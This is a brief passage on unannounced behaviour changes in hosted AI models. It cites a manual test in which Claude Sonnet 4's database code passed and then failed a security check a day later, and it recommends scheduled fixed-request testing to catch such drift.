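Some changes to hosted models come without notice. In a small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database task passed every check one day and failed a security check the next, with no announced update. Random variation could also explain a single case like this. A team that uses a hosted model can run a small fixed set of requests on a schedule and repeat the larger test when the failure rate changes by more than chance would explain.
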